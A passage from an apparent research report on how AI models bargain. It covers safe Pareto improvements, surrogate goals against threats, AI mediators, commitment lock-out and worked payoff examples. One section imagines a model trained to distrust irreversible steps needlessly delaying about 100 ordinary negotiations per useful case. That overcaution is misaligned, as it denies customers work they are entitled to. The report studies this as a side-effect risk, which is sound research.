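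A short list also makes the model refuse good offers that aren't on it. If one developer's models accept only simulated wars and another's accept only lotteries, a model from the first will fight a model from the second even though both would prefer either arrangement to a war. Developers could prevent this by agreeing on a common list, which would be easiest before any of their models are in a dispute.

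### Leaving the comparison to an outside procedure

A model could also agree to let a mediator or software compare the two ways of bargaining. Each side would report its options and payoffs, and the procedure would return either a safe replacement for the bad outcomes or a notice that it had found none. The model would need to describe the dispute correctly, have good reason to trust the procedure, and keep to the result, but it wouldn't need to understand equivalence.

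Software of the kind Sauerberg and Oesterheld wrote could do the calculation for small games. Forethought describes how two parties might choose an AI arbiter for a different purpose, to settle a bet on a question such as whether there are objective moral facts. The parties choose a model from a developer they both roughly trust and agree on the wording of the question and the date. They can require the model to pass tests for fairness, openness and rigour, and the model can declare the deal void.

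An AI arbiter has no personal relationship with the parties, and its biases may be easier to audit than a person's. But Forethought points out that the parties would also have to negotiate which model and prompt to use. For SPIs, each party would favour an arbiter that tended to select the SPIs that party liked best.

The result also depends on what the parties report. Suppose a mediator sets the lottery's odds by averaging A's and B's estimates of A's chance of winning the war. If both honestly report 0.6, A gains 10 compared with fighting. If B falsely reports 0.4, the average falls to 0.5, so A does no better than it would by fighting and B gets the whole benefit. A mediator that collected its own evidence would be harder to fool, but the parties might have to reveal military secrets to it.

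In its 2024 research proposals, Forethought suggests that AI mediators could also find acceptable deals among more parties and options than people can manage, with people approving the final result. Parties might also lose less bargaining power by exploring a proposal through an AI, because they could dismiss anything it said as an error, but this would also make the AI's statements less reliable as promises.

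### Handling one class of threats

The experiments with burned money showed that fine-tuning and translation can make a model treat one class of surrogate threats like default threats. The model doesn't have to estimate how likely a threat is. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast this with paying a potential threatener to leave the target alone, where the right payment depends on what she would otherwise have done.

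The protection covers only the chosen class, and even a simple class can have an unclear boundary. Some models in the experiments took "burning money" to mean wasting it, so they gave in to some pointless threats until the researchers clarified the prompt.

It is also unclear whether the behaviour would last. Forethought proposed testing whether models try to keep a surrogate goal when they modify themselves or design future systems, but Oesterheld and colleagues did not test this. A model that has only learned how to respond may have no reason to pass the response on to a successor, and that successor may face the most serious threats.

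### What a mistake costs

An offer's label is poor evidence of what the offer does. In an example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), two agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 negotiate over an item for which the seller would accept $1.29. The seller asks for $1.95, a 51% markup, and calls it a "fair price". A model could also call a one-sided offer an SPI, and the label might even be technically correct.

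In the earlier example, a war over a prize of 100 is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. Suppose that when they reach a deal, each gets its war payoff plus half of the 20 they save by not fighting, so A gets 60 and B gets 40. B proposes that if talks fail, they hold a lottery for the prize instead of fighting, with A winning with probability 0.52. The lottery is worth 52 to A and 48 to B, so both do better than in the war. If their original strategies stay the same, this is an SPI on a game that treats the war as a single outcome.

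But B has no reason to settle for 40 when failed talks are worth 48 to it. The two fallbacks add up to 100, so any deal will now give A 52 instead of 60. A gains 2 if the talks would have failed and loses 8 if they would have succeeded. If the chance of failure was 10%, accepting leaves A worse off by 7 on average. A model that checks only whether both sides prefer the lottery to the war will mistakenly accept.

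Suppose that B offers a lottery at the war's odds. It is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so it improves both fallbacks by 10 and leaves the expected deal at 60 and 40. A model might refuse because it confuses this lottery with the skewed one, or because it assumes that anything B proposes must be bad for A. Refusing leaves A worse off by 10 whenever talks fail, or by 1 on average. In this dispute, A loses seven times as much on average by mistakenly accepting the skewed lottery as by mistakenly refusing this one. If A can't tell which lottery B is offering, it should accept only if it is more than 87.5% confident that the lottery uses the war's odds.

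Accepting the lottery becomes more favorable to A as war becomes more destructive. Let *W* be the damage war does to each side, *f* the chance that talks fail, and *s* the number of percentage points by which the lottery understates A's chance of winning. Accepting the lottery changes A's average payoff by *f* × *W* − *s*. The table keeps *f* at 10% and uses the same two lotteries.

| Cost of war to each side | Effect on A of refusing the honest lottery | Effect on A of accepting the skewed lottery |
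|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | −7 |
| 50 | −5 | −3 |
| 200 | −20 | +12 |

When war costs each side 200, A does better with the skewed lottery than with no lottery, so accepting it is no longer a mistake. This is a reason to lean towards acceptance in the disputes that matter most. But if B knows that A will accept anything better than refusal, B can skew the lottery by nearly 20 points and take almost the whole benefit. If the model insists on a lottery with the same odds as the war, B has no reason to try this, provided that B knows about the policy and the two can agree on what those odds are. If they can't agree, the policy may lead to war.

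### Effects on other behaviour

DiGiovanni warns that attempts to prevent lock-out could have large, harmful side effects on behaviour. This is partly why he focuses on narrow failures of reasoning rather than broad patterns of bargaining. By default, he would also keep his planned benchmark for AI research assistants internal rather than offer it to AI companies as a training target, because better conceptual reasoning in general could have dangerous uses.

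Nobody has measured the side effects of most of these partial dispositions, but some are easy to imagine. A model trained to distrust irreversible steps might hesitate to sign an ordinary contract. It might also reject a commitment that would prevent a conflict, such as a promise to destroy a weapon. Suppose one negotiation in 10,000 carries a risk of lock-out, and training makes the model needlessly delay 1% of the rest. It will then delay about 100 ordinary negotiations for every one in which caution could help. Customers would complain, and the developer might remove the habit before it prevented a lock-out.

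Training a model to accept SPIs could also make it more agreeable in general. If clashes happen in only one dispute in 1,000, an SPI may be worth only 0.1 per dispute, as in the earlier example. If the training also lowers the model's share of every ordinary deal by 1, the model loses about ten times as much as it gains from the SPI. Developers could detect this side effect by having the model negotiate with the same counterparts before and after training, in disputes where no SPI is available. They would need to include rare, high-stakes disputes, since an average over ordinary ones would be weak evidence about the cases that justify the training.

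### When the counterpart lacks the disposition

A target can adopt a surrogate goal without the threatener's cooperation. If the threatener ignores that goal and makes the default threat, a target that treats default and surrogate threats alike responds as it would have without the surrogate goal.

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this is no longer true if the target also becomes less willing to give in to default threats. A threatener who overlooked the surrogate, perhaps through incompetence, would then face a more stubborn target, and more threats might end in real harm.

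Known forms and outside procedures have no effect unless the counterpart agrees to use them. If it declines, the model can bargain as it would have anyway, although the counterpart may still take the model's willingness to use them as a sign of weakness.

Restraint about commitments can help even when only one side shows it. In the earlier example of two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource, one AI's restraint is enough to prevent the clash, but a counterpart that expects this restraint can lock in 90% instead. DiGiovanni also raises the possibility that SPIs are harder to arrange once one side has moved first, in which case waiting too long could itself cause lock-out.

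An AI can commit to its 60% early and still keep SPIs possible by using a renegotiation program that withholds the fallback from counterparts that bargain harder because of it. To apply that condition, the AI has to predict how the counterpart will respond, which the simple habit of pausing was supposed to make unnecessary. It could copy the program from a list of known forms, but it would still need evidence that the counterpart won't bargain harder because of the fallback.
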